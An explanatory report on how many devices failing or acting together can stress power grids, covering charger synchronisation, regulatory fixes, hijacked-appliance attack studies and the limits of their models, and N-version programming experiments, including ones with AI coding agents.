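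The supplier fixes the prices in these tariffs in advance. If the price also responds to demand, devices can push it up and down. Suppose that every extra 100 MW of demand raises the next half hour's price by £5 per megawatt-hour, and that chargers cut their demand by 10 MW for every £1 increase. A surge of 100 MW raises the price by £5, demand in the next half hour is 50 MW below normal, the price falls, demand rises to 25 MW above normal, and the disturbance dies away. Chargers that cut their demand by 30 MW for every £1 would each save their owners more money, at least on paper, but they would make the grid unstable. The same surge would produce a drop of 150 MW, then a rise of 225 MW, and the swings would grow until the chargers had no more demand to move.

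Some projects use transactive control, in which devices bid for power in a local market. Demonstrations with real homes have reduced peak demand and congestion. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (2017) found in simulations that devices could synchronise when prices changed sharply, when bids were too similar, or when the limit on the local line was so low that demand kept reaching it.

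Learned controllers could either synchronise charging or spread it out. Copies of one model, trained on last year's prices, would probably all pick the same cheap hours, which would stop being cheap once enough chargers used them. A developer could instead train the copies together and penalise them for overloading the grid, which might teach them to spread out their charging. There seems to be little published evidence yet on how fleets of learning agents behave. In Samende and colleagues' trial, a tariff and a simple schedule were enough to make cars charge at the same time.

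### Britain's random delay

In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers to wait, by default, for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second. Chargers must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable so that the delay can grow as more people buy electric cars.

Sygensys calculates that the default delay won't be enough. In some of its scenarios for 2035, demand from chargers peaks at 20 GW. If they all started within the same ten minutes, demand would rise by 2 GW a minute. Spreading the starts over the full 30 minutes would still raise it by about 670 MW a minute. When three cables linking Britain to its neighbours changed their flows together, at up to 275 MW a minute, the grid's frequency moved just outside its operating limits. Sygensys has a commercial interest in the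 problem because it develops technology for managing demand, and it warns that some of its scenarios are extreme cases. But in *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?*, the Energy Networks Association also expects to need something else as charging demand grows.

The rule has gaps too. Drivers can override the delay, and it doesn't apply when the car does the timing instead of the charger. The regulations also define weekday peak hours (8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m.) to keep chargers out of the peak, but this may give them another shared starting time. Sygensys expects demand to jump when those hours end.

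The most important gap may be the exception for demand response. *Smart charge point regulations explained*, by the charger maker myenergi, explains that a charger providing this service is excluded from the ten-minute delay. The exception makes sense because a grid operator short of power may need help within seconds, but it means that the aggregator has to spread out its own commands.

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after measurement of the rule's effect. Sygensys shows a sudden change in grid frequency at 00:30 on one night in December 2021, when a supplier's cheap rate began, but it cautions that this doesn't prove the tariff was the cause. The half-hourly smart-meter readings that suppliers use for billing can't settle the question, because the whole ten-minute ramp can fit inside one reading.

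### Chargers that switch off together

Devices can also stop together when a brief dip in voltage makes each one disconnect to protect itself.

Kundu and Hiskens (2014), in *Overvoltages due to Synchronous Tripping of Plug-in Electric-Vehicle Chargers Following Voltage Dips*, studied how chargers disconnecting together would affect the lines that supply a neighbourhood. An American standard required chargers to keep working for up to two seconds if voltage fell to 80% of normal, and to survive a complete loss of voltage for a fifth of a second. It did not explicitly cover a longer dip to, for example, 60%, so many chargers would probably disconnect. Most charging happens at night, when little else is running. A typical charger draws about 5 kW, compared with an average of 1.3 kW for a household, so when chargers disconnect, much of the load disappears.

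The danger is that the voltage rises too high when the dip ends. Equipment on the line has been holding the voltage up against a heavy load, and much of that load is now gone. Above 110% of normal, other devices start to disconnect, including chargers that stayed connected through the dip, and the voltage rises further. The equipment that normally corrects the voltage takes at least a few seconds to act.

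In the simplest model, with a single line and a single load, losing about 27% of the load was enough to raise the voltage to 110%. On a model of a real line in Arizona, which is long and lightly loaded, slightly under 20% was enough. Kundu and Hiskens also simulated a 0.3-second voltage dip on a line where chargers made up half of the load, repeating it 1,000 times with different assumptions about how the chargers' power depends on voltage. About half of the chargers disconnected, and the voltage passed 110% somewhere on the line in every run.

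These results depend on a high share of chargers and on a pattern of disconnection that was assumed rather than measured. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory later based a model on tests of six electric cars that were on sale, and concluded that manufacturers can program chargers to respond to dips in a way that suits the grid without significantly inconveniencing drivers. Kundu and Hiskens had likewise expected a better standard to solve the problem. Some equipment still falls well short of that, though. In a Sygensys test, an interruption of a tenth of a second stopped one British charging set until somebody reset it by hand.

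### Germany's 50.2 hertz rule

Germany discovered that its solar panels shared a setting only after it had installed them in great numbers. Döring, an energy consultant, explains that a rule from 2005 and 2006 required small generators to switch off immediately if grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The rule made sense at the time, because removing some supply is the right response to a high frequency and there was very little solar power.

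DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* describes how generous subsidies then led to rapid growth in solar power. In *Grid-related ancillary services*, the German economics ministry (BMWi) compared the capacity at risk to that of 9 to 13 large power stations. The reserve for the whole continental grid could cover a loss of up to 3 GW. On a sunny day, a modest surplus of power could therefore have turned into a shortage far beyond the reserve, because every inverter followed the rule to switch off at 50.2 Hz.

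FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) estimated that modifying the solar installations would cost between €65 million and €175 million. An ordinance in July 2012 allowed three years for the work and made grid operators pay for it. According to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014), about 90,000 of the larger systems should have been ready by May 2014, but the work ran late because it involved network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. Systems of 10 kW or less were exempt.

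pv Europe's *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out* reports that the older systems above that size now switch off at different frequencies, and that newer ones reduce their output gradually as frequency rises. Staggering the switch-off frequencies works better than a random delay does for heaters, which still have to start eventually. When the first inverters switch off, the surplus shrinks and frequency may stop rising, in which case the rest don't have to switch off.

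### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire caused a series of short circuits on high-voltage lines in southern California. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) found that the worst of them, at 11:45 a.m., led solar plants across a wide area to stop supplying 1,178 MW. The short circuit lasted about 42 milliseconds and did not cut off any of the plants, but their inverters reacted to a low frequency that didn't exist.

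About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that miscalculated the grid's frequency. Alternating current normally follows a smooth wave, and an inverter calculates frequency from the wave's shape. The short circuit made the wave jump, which distorted its shape, and the software calculated a frequency below 57 hertz when the real frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. The manufacturer had set the inverters to disconnect within 10 milliseconds, before the wave could recover.

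This is the closest of the three cases to an ordinary fault, since the readings were wrong, but the inverters disconnected immediately by design. A reliability standard listed 57 hertz as the point for an "instantaneous trip", and manufacturers thought this required their inverters to disconnect there. NERC said the standard should make clear that it permitted disconnection but didn't require it. Manufacturers had also designed most inverters to pause when voltage fell below 90% of normal, which removed about another 450 MW. The paused inverters took about two minutes to return to full output.

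Frequency recovered in about seven minutes. Once the operators knew what to look for, they found ten more such events by May 2017, with losses of 30 to 579 MW. The manufacturer whose inverters had misread the frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency, ample time for a distorted wave to settle. The pauses were harder to fix. One manufacturer said 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement.

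Similar losses still happen. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists four in 2024. In one, on 25 March, routine protection cleared the original fault correctly, but the grid lost 1,046 MW of solar and wind power anyway.

### Data centres in Virginia

In Virginia, the devices that disconnected were using power instead of supplying it, and two automatic safeguards worked against each other. On the evening of 10 July 2024, lightning protection failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's controls repeatedly tried to reconnect it, as such controls normally do after a short circuit in case the problem has gone. The problem remained, so the attempts produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

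A data centre can run on batteries through one such dip. But NERC learned from the owners that many sites also count the dips, and typically switch to back-up power after three within a minute, staying on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. This is a reasonable precaution for each site, because repeated dips may mean that a longer power cut is coming. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of the total 1,500 MW loss occurred then and lasted for hours. The people who set the line to reconnect and those who set the data centres to count dips don't seem to have planned for each other's equipment.

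The consequences were mild. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and voltage at 7% above normal, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it. NERC was also concerned that large loads, much like the heaters, would suddenly increase demand on the grid if they all reconnected at once.

The larger event in July 2026 included a second wave of disconnections, as Kundu and Hiskens had predicted for car chargers. According to PJM, data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected first, and the resulting rise in voltage made others drawing 1,099 MW disconnect too.

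Six days before that event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable reliability standards for data centres and similar loads by 31 December 2026. These first standards will not specify which dips in voltage or frequency a data centre must ride through. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

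## Could hijacked appliances black out a power grid?

Hijacked appliances could probably force a grid operator to disconnect some customers, but the published simulations don't show that they could black out a large, well-run grid. The most alarming results came from models that left out important safeguards. When other researchers included those safeguards in a much larger model, even 24 million hijacked air conditioners did not cause a system-wide blackout. No such attack appears to have happened. Criminals have taken over millions of devices, but mostly low-power ones such as cameras and routers.

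### The case for alarm

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulates what would happen to a grid if an attacker switched on a botnet of air conditioners and heaters all at once. A botnet is a large group of hijacked devices controlled by one operator, and the paper assumes the attacker has already built one.

Researchers raised demand by 30% on a standard test grid with three generators. Frequency fell below 58.2 hertz, the level at which they assumed generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole grid shut down in less than ten seconds. They estimated that 90,000 air conditioners drawing 1 kW each would be enough to cause this. The number is small because the test grid is small. Together, the air conditioners would draw 90 MW, less than a tenth of the automatic reserve that Britain's grid operator held in August 2019.

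They also found that a small rise in demand can make power lines fail one after another. When demand rises, generators produce more, and the extra power can push a line past its limit. If that line disconnects, its power shifts to other lines and may overload them too. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak, a 1% rise in demand, about 210 MW, started a cascade in which 263 lines failed and 86% of demand lost its supply.

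The same 1% rise caused only one line to fail on a 2004 version of the Polish grid, and nobody lost power. A 10% rise there caused an outage affecting 46% of demand. Soltan and colleagues suggest that the 2008 grid was more fragile partly because more of its lines were already heavily loaded. The 86% figure therefore depends a good deal on how much spare capacity the lines had that day.

An attack could also be costly without causing a blackout. In another simulation, a 5% rise in demand at peak hours raised the cost of running the grid by about 20%, under worst-case assumptions about the price of reserve power.

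Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully modelled load shedding and similar controls, so their cascades may show only the worst case. They also noted that air conditioners can take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which may be too slow to cause a sudden drop in frequency, and that the hijacked devices all have to be on the same grid, whereas a botnet that attacks websites can use devices anywhere in the world.

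### Putting the safeguards back

A year later, Huang and colleagues ran similar tests on a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points. Soltan and colleagues had studied frequency on one grid and overloaded lines on another, so neither result could affect the other. Huang and colleagues made the simulation more realistic by linking the two. Their program first simulates how frequency responds, including any generators or customers that disconnect. It then calculates the flow on every line and identifies which protective device would act next. It repeats these steps until nothing else disconnects.

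Load shedding accounts for much of the difference in the results. In the larger model, it starts when frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, while generators stay connected for at least 30 seconds unless frequency falls to 58 hertz. The operator therefore cuts off some customers before any power stations disconnect. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of load shedding by raising demand by 15% on the three-generator test grid. Every generator disconnected without load shedding, but when the grid cut off 15% of demand, frequency stabilised and every generator kept running.

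The two groups also treated overloaded lines differently. Soltan and colleagues removed a line as soon as the power on it exceeded its rated limit. A real line can carry too much current for a while, and the relay that protects it waits longer when the overload is small. Huang and colleagues used a relay manufacturer's formula, which with their settings becomes

seconds until the line disconnects = 0.007 ÷ ((I ÷ I₀)^0.02 − 1),

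where I is the current on the line and I₀ is the relay's threshold, set at twice the line's rated limit. A line at 2.2 times its limit disconnects after 3.7 seconds, and a line at three times its limit after 0.9 seconds. At twice its limit or below, it never disconnects.

That is probably too lenient over a longer period, because an overloaded line heats up and sags, and may touch a tree. Soltan and colleagues point out that this happened in the 2003 blackouts in Italy and in North America, where the affected area had some 50 million people. But the leniency probably matters little for demand rises of 1% or 10%, because neither left any additional lines overloaded in the larger model.

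Huang and colleagues also doubted that the Polish model represented a properly run grid, arguing that a grid that collapses after a 1% rise in demand does not meet the N-1 rule. The rule requires a grid to withstand the sudden loss of a large power station, which has a broadly similar effect to a sudden rise in demand. Texas keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case it loses two nuclear units at once, while 1% of its peak demand is only about 700 MW.

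| Study | Model grid | Change in demand | Air conditioners needed, by the paper's count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Three generators | 30% rise | 90,000 | Every generator disconnects |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, summer 2008 | 1% rise | 210,000 | 86% of demand loses supply |
| Huang and colleagues | Over 5,000 connection points | 1% rise | 822,000 | No protective equipment acts |
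| Huang and colleagues | Over 5,000 connection points | 10% rise | Over 8 million | Load shedding cuts 5% of demand |
| Huang and colleagues | Over 5,000 connection points | 30% rise | 24 million | Load shedding reaches 25%, and the grid splits into islands |

The islands in the last row are parts of the grid running at different frequencies. By the end of the simulation, those frequencies had stopped drifting apart but had not converged, and each island would have been more vulnerable to another fault. Huang and colleagues also tested a sudden 30% fall in demand. The resulting rise in frequency caused a quarter of the generation to disconnect, which brought the frequency back to nearly 60 hertz.

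"No blackout" therefore means the grid as a whole kept running. Cutting off 25% of demand would still be a disaster for the people affected. In Britain in August 2019, cutting off 4% of demand left more than a million customers without power. But operators can reconnect customers much faster when the rest of the grid is working than when they have to restart all of it.

Load shedding also disconnects some of the hijacked devices, so an attacker who tried again would have fewer to use. However, the operator would have fewer customers left to disconnect.

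These results depend on the safeguards working. Huang and colleagues note that some past blackouts occurred because a protective device was set incorrectly and operators wrongly believed they met the N-1 rule. The model also spread the hijacked devices evenly across the grid, and the simulations covered only a short time after each attack. The operator required that the grid's name and layout stay confidential, so other researchers can't repeat the work exactly. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) argued that an attacker who knew more about the grid and its condition could launch more sophisticated attacks than earlier studies had tested against these safeguards.

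### A British test with batteries

Britain's grid operator publishes a realistic model of its high-voltage network, so researchers can use it without having to keep it secret. The model divides Great Britain into 36 zones and has a total demand of about 40 GW. In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) used it to find the smallest sudden rise in demand that would start load shedding. The government was planning security rules for businesses that control large amounts of demand, and they hoped the result would help it decide which companies to include.

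Without batteries, load shedding began after demand rose by 1,027 MW, or about 2.6%. The researchers then added batteries that respond automatically to changes in frequency, as many on the real grid do. The threshold rose to 1,431 MW with 400 MW of batteries, 1,541 MW with 500 MW, and 1,633 MW with 600 MW. Each megawatt of batteries therefore let the model grid withstand about one more megawatt of sudden demand.

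In all of these cases, disconnecting 5% of demand stopped the fall in frequency, which then recovered at least partly. The simulations don't show a national blackout, but the paper describes the thresholds as the point beyond which cascading failures may begin.

In August 2019, the real grid did better than the model without batteries. It began shedding load only after losing at least 1,990 MW of generation. The comparison isn't exact, because the real losses came in stages and the model is based on plans from 2013. But it suggests that 1,027 MW is a cautious figure for a grid with working reserves.

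The comparison may become less reassuring as the grid changes. Maksud and Lakshminarayana report that the operator now aims to keep at least 96 gigajoules of energy in the grid's spinning machines, down from 140 in 2022, so fast batteries must make up for the lost inertia.

Small delays also helped. When the 1,541 MW rise arrived in three steps over five seconds instead of all at once, frequency took 85 seconds to reach the load-shedding level, up from 28. A smaller rise of 881 MW had pushed frequency just outside its normal range, but frequency stayed within that range when the researchers spread the rise out in the same way. Maksud and Lakshminarayana concluded that delays built into devices could make attacks considerably less harmful. Britain already requires a random delay in car chargers for a different reason, but the delay would help against hijacking only if the hijacker couldn't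 turn it off.

### How much can Sweden's grid lose?

*The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) reached a more worrying conclusion, that attacks using Sweden's flexible electrical equipment were already feasible and posed a significant threat to the national grid. This equipment includes batteries, heat pumps, car chargers and other devices that aggregators can use to balance the grid. A 2023 forecast put its total flexible capacity at 1,747 MW in 2025.

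They tested this on the three-generator grid model that Soltan and colleagues had used, scaling the results to Swedish conditions. They chose it over a more detailed model of Hawaii's grid because it responded to an 8% rise in demand much as the Swedish grid had when a nuclear reactor disconnected in 2011. The model also came close to reproducing the lowest frequencies recorded in two later incidents.

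This makes the model useful for estimating how far frequency first falls, but much less useful for predicting a blackout. It has no limits on power lines and no protective relays, so it can't simulate one failure leading to the next. The simulated grid also stabilises in about 12 seconds, while the real grid takes about 30.

The incidents that the researchers used to check the model are better evidence of what the real grid can withstand.

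| Date | What happened | Sudden imbalance | Lowest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The Oskarshamn 3 nuclear reactor disconnected | 1,400 MW | 49.36 hertz |
| February 2023 | The flow on the Nordlink power cable unexpectedly reversed | 1,675 MW | 49.41 hertz |
| April 2023 | Several generators disconnected, including two nuclear reactors | 2,130 MW | 49.3 hertz |

The Nordic grid, which Sweden shares with its neighbours, recovered every time. In April 2023, it did so without automatic load shedding, which would have started at 48.8 hertz. The imbalance that month was larger than the combined capacity of all the flexible devices Sweden was expected to have in 2025, so an attacker using every one of them at full power would have caused a smaller shock.

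Myrén and colleagues overlook this when they write that copying the three incidents would take less than 1,747 MW, since the largest was 2,130 MW. Their own results point the same way. They found that the lowest frequency after an attack is roughly

49.92 − 0.06 × (the attack's size as a percentage of Sweden's average generation).

The full 1,747 MW is just under 10% of average generation and would pull frequency down to a low of about 49.3 hertz, the same as in April 2023. In another test, a hypothetical attacker used 1,000 MW of large batteries to push frequency up. If the grid's reserves responded at once, frequency stayed within its normal range.

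Frequency fell below 49.5 hertz in all three incidents without causing a collapse. The researchers treat such a fall as dangerous in itself, which is partly fair because a grid that has just used its reserves is less able to deal with a second fault, and an attacker could repeat the disturbance.

Their warning is more convincing for the future. In the same forecast, flexible capacity reaches 8,000 MW by 2030, nearly four times the largest imbalance in the table. More than half of that would be in hydrogen production, where an attacker would be targeting industrial plants rather than household appliances. Sweden could also increase its reserves before then.

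### Three gigawatts of solar power

With solar panels, one manufacturer may be able to reach far more power than any single power station produces. The best-known estimate is in *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the industry's trade association, SolarPower Europe, commissioned from the consultancy DNV. DNV concluded that a targeted compromise of 3 GW of solar capacity could have significant consequences for Europe's grid, and that more than a dozen manufacturers control well over that amount.

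Europe had about 337 GW of solar capacity in 2024, so 3 GW is less than 1% of the total. DNV estimated each manufacturer's share from inverter shipments to Europe between 2015 and 2023, which totaled about 350 GW. Huawei had shipped 114 GW, nearly a third, and Sungrow 54 GW. DNV then assumed that each company could control, or send updates to, 70% of the inverters it had sold. It counted seven companies that could each control or update more than 10 GW, and 13 that could do so for more than 5 GW. The shipment figures printed in the report give six and 12, but the market is clearly concentrated by either count.

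These figures measure potential access. DNV assumed that anyone with remote access to an inverter could also start and stop it, change its settings and install new software. It based this on the weak access controls it had found when inspecting solar sites, and said that the assumption would not hold for every installation. Capacity also overstates the power the inverters usually supply, because panels produce less than their rated output most of the time and nothing at night.

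The 3 GW figure is hard to check. DNV used grid models from the association of European grid operators, but kept its scenarios, assumptions and detailed results in a confidential appendix. Secrecy is reasonable for this kind of research, but outsiders can't tell how likely the serious outcomes were or how unusual the conditions had to be.

A simple loss of 3 GW would probably not black out the European grid. The continental reserve can cover a loss of up to that size. In 2023, two French nuclear power stations disconnected at the same time, removing 2.66 GW, and frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, which DNV cites as evidence that the grid is quite resilient. DNV was more worried about sudden changes in voltage, which could cause other generators and lines to disconnect. It said it was unclear how far, and how quickly, existing controls would correct them. The day before SolarPower Europe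 published DNV's report, voltage problems caused the Iberian blackout, although that wasn't an attack.

SolarPower Europe has commercial interests on both sides of this question. A report describing solar power as a security risk is bad publicity for its members. But the report also recommends limiting remote control from outside the European Union and other trusted countries, which would burden the Chinese companies that dominate the market and could help their European competitors.

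### Access to a device and control of its power

All these studies assume that the attacker already controls how much power the devices use. The botnets that criminals have built don't usually give them that control. Mirai, which Soltan and colleagues use as an example of what is possible, took over about 600,000 devices within a few months, including cameras, video recorders and routers. Its operators used them to flood websites with traffic, which a hijacked device can do with only an internet connection.

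More recent botnets are larger. In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany took action against four, called Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. American prosecutors quoted by Cybersecurity Dive said the operators had hijacked more than three million devices worldwide, including hundreds of thousands in one country. SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* reports that the devices again included video recorders, cameras and routers.

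At a rough guess of 10 watts each, the three million devices together use 30 MW. Switching them all off at once would hardly affect even one national grid, and they were spread around the world. The hijacking shows that criminals can take over millions of devices, but it is poor evidence that they could change demand by gigawatts.

Heaters and air conditioners use about a hundred times as much power. Soltan and colleagues estimated that smart thermostats in North America could give an attacker control of 35 GW, assuming two 1-kW air conditioners in each of the 17.5 million homes that had such thermostats in 2018. But an air conditioner that is already running can't add its full power again, and one that is off can't reduce demand. An appliance's safety controls may also block a command. An attacker with access to an app or thermostat could therefore add or remove less power at a given moment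 than the devices' total rating.

The difference between access and control also matters for attacks on energy companies. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes the aim as purely destructive. The attackers damaged equipment where the farms connect to the grid, and the grid operator could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity.

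The attackers also tried to destroy data at a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Security software blocked the attempt, and the heat stayed on. These first findings suggested that the attacks had not physically harmed the energy supply.

That account was incomplete. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents. The attackers caused a steam turbine and a water treatment system to shut down, interrupting the combined production of heat and electricity. Staff responded quickly, the outage was short, and residents did not lose their heating.

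Like the German wind turbines that lost their satellite link in 2022, Poland's wind and solar farms kept generating without their usual connection. The smaller heat plant is more worrying because the attackers did interrupt a physical process there. But that was one site, and it doesn't show that they could have done the same at all the farms.

Attackers have caused blackouts by hacking electricity companies rather than their customers' appliances. Huang and colleagues describe how intruders got into the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies in December 2015. The attack disconnected 30 substations for three hours, and about 225,000 customers lost power. A year later, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for more than an hour.

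## Does using different models prevent simultaneous failure?

Using different models doesn't prevent simultaneous failures, but it can make them rarer or smaller. People use the word "diversity" for two ways of doing this. An operator can put several models on each device and have them check each other, so that a mistake by one model does no harm. This makes fleet-wide failures less frequent but no smaller, because every device still carries the same models. If three models vote on what each car does next, an input that fools two of them can fool the whole fleet. The operator can instead run different parts of the fleet on different models, so that a fault in one model stops only some of the devices. Each failure is then smaller, but failures usually happen more often.

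### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same job, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and it had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their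 answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

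About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Similar teaching doesn't seem to be the reason, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. One was in the check for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot about 180. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37.

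The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that in the same experiment, groups of three were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

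### Why separate work doesn't give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that versions of a program written by teams with no influence on each other can still fail together, just because some inputs are harder than others.

Let q(x) be the chance that a newly developed version fails on input x. For an input chosen at random, the chance that one version fails is the mean of q. On a particular input x, two separately developed versions both fail with probability q(x) × q(x), so over all inputs the chance that both fail is the mean of q². The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Therefore

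Pr(both fail) = (mean of q)² + variance of q.

The first term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, so on average two versions developed in this way fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose q, the chance that a version fails on a given input, is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. One version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1% of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate of 1 in a million expected if their failures were independent. This is because the first version fails only on inputs in that 1%, and the second fails on a tenth of those. The second version is still worth having if the device needs only one of them to work, because it prevents nine out of ten failures.

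Adding versions to a majority vote makes failure more likely on inputs that most versions get wrong. If 60% of versions would fail on an input, a majority vote of three versions chosen at random is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 68% of the time. For driving models, such inputs are most likely to come from rare events like floods.

### When two models disagree

With only two versions there is no majority, so engineers must decide what the device does when the answers differ. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems. When the versions disagreed on the Airbus A310, the slat and flap controls disconnected after a short delay, and the crew had backup procedures. When they disagreed on Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red.

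A train can safely stop at a red signal when two versions disagree, but stopping can be a poor response for a car in traffic. In the example above, the two versions disagree on 18 inputs in 10,000, while a single version fails on 10. Cars with two models would therefore make far fewer undetected mistakes but stop more often. Many might also stop at the same time, since a power cut or a storm gives many cars hard inputs in the same hour.

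Driving models are also harder to compare than programs that have one right output for each input. Two good models may pass a parked truck at different speeds or on different sides, and a car that stopped at every such difference would stop too often to be useful. An operator can avoid some of these stops by giving the second model a narrower job, such as predicting collisions, and letting it overrule the first only when it predicts one.

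### Making the versions differ on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that have to work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. What is hard for one method may then be easy for the other. If q_A and q_B are the chances of failure under methods A and B,

Pr(both fail) = (mean of q_A) × (mean of q_B) + covariance of q_A and q_B.

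The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. In the table, each method has a 0.1 chance of failing on each input in its own hardest 1% and never fails on the rest.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both versions fail on |
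|---|---|
| All | 1 input in 10,000 |
| Half | 1 input in 20,000 |
| 1%, as chance would produce | 1 input in a million |
| None | No inputs |

The result is a reason to choose versions that work in different ways, rather than versions that merely come from different companies. Littlewood and colleagues mention aircraft that estimate speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles. Similarly, a camera-based driving model and a radar that brakes for solid objects probably have trouble with fewer of the same inputs than two camera-based models do.

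It is hard to find out which row of the table applies. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in testing and debugging, which make each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. For example, if every robotaxi company trained its cars to pass the same official test, the remaining failures would tend to be ones the test had missed.

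### The experiment repeated with AI

AI has made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes on a million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake, computing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

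Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and discarding it would have reduced the average to about 173. Voting protected well against that program but hardly at all against the shared mistake. A group still failed on about 419 inputs when most of its programs had made that mistake.

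Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues measured how much mixing models helps in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They had twelve models, mostly small or older ones, write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, that figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed, which is discouraging if diversity is meant mainly to protect against unusual events. More encouragingly, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models.

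Both studies tested programs that AI had written, not models controlling machines, so driving models could share more or fewer mistakes than these programs did. But in both studies, as in 1986, different authors made some of the same mistakes, and voting still helped.

### Dividing the fleet

Suppose a million devices run on one model, which fails on one day in 1,000 and stops them all. An average of 1,000 devices stop each day. If the operator splits the fleet evenly among three models that are each as reliable as the first, each failure stops only a third of the devices, but three models can fail, so the average is still 1,000 devices a day.

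The sizes of the failures do change, and how much depends on whether the models are likely to fail on the same days. The last row of the table applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to days instead of inputs. It assumes that 1% of days are hard, perhaps because of storms, and that each model has a 10% chance of failing on a hard day.

| Arrangement | Some devices fail | At least two-thirds fail | All devices fail |
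|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
| Three models that fail independently | 1 day in 334 | 1 day in 334,000 | 1 day in a billion |
| Three models with the same hard days | 1 day in 369 | 1 day in 3,570 | 1 day in 100,000 |

If harm is proportional to the number of devices that fail, splitting the fleet among different models makes incidents more frequent without reducing total harm. Splitting helps when harm rises faster than the number of failed devices. For example, when devices have to wait for repair crews, the total delay grows with the square of the number of failed devices. If the fleet is split equally among three models, each incident affects a third as many devices and causes a ninth of the delay, so even with three times as many incidents, the total delay falls to a third.

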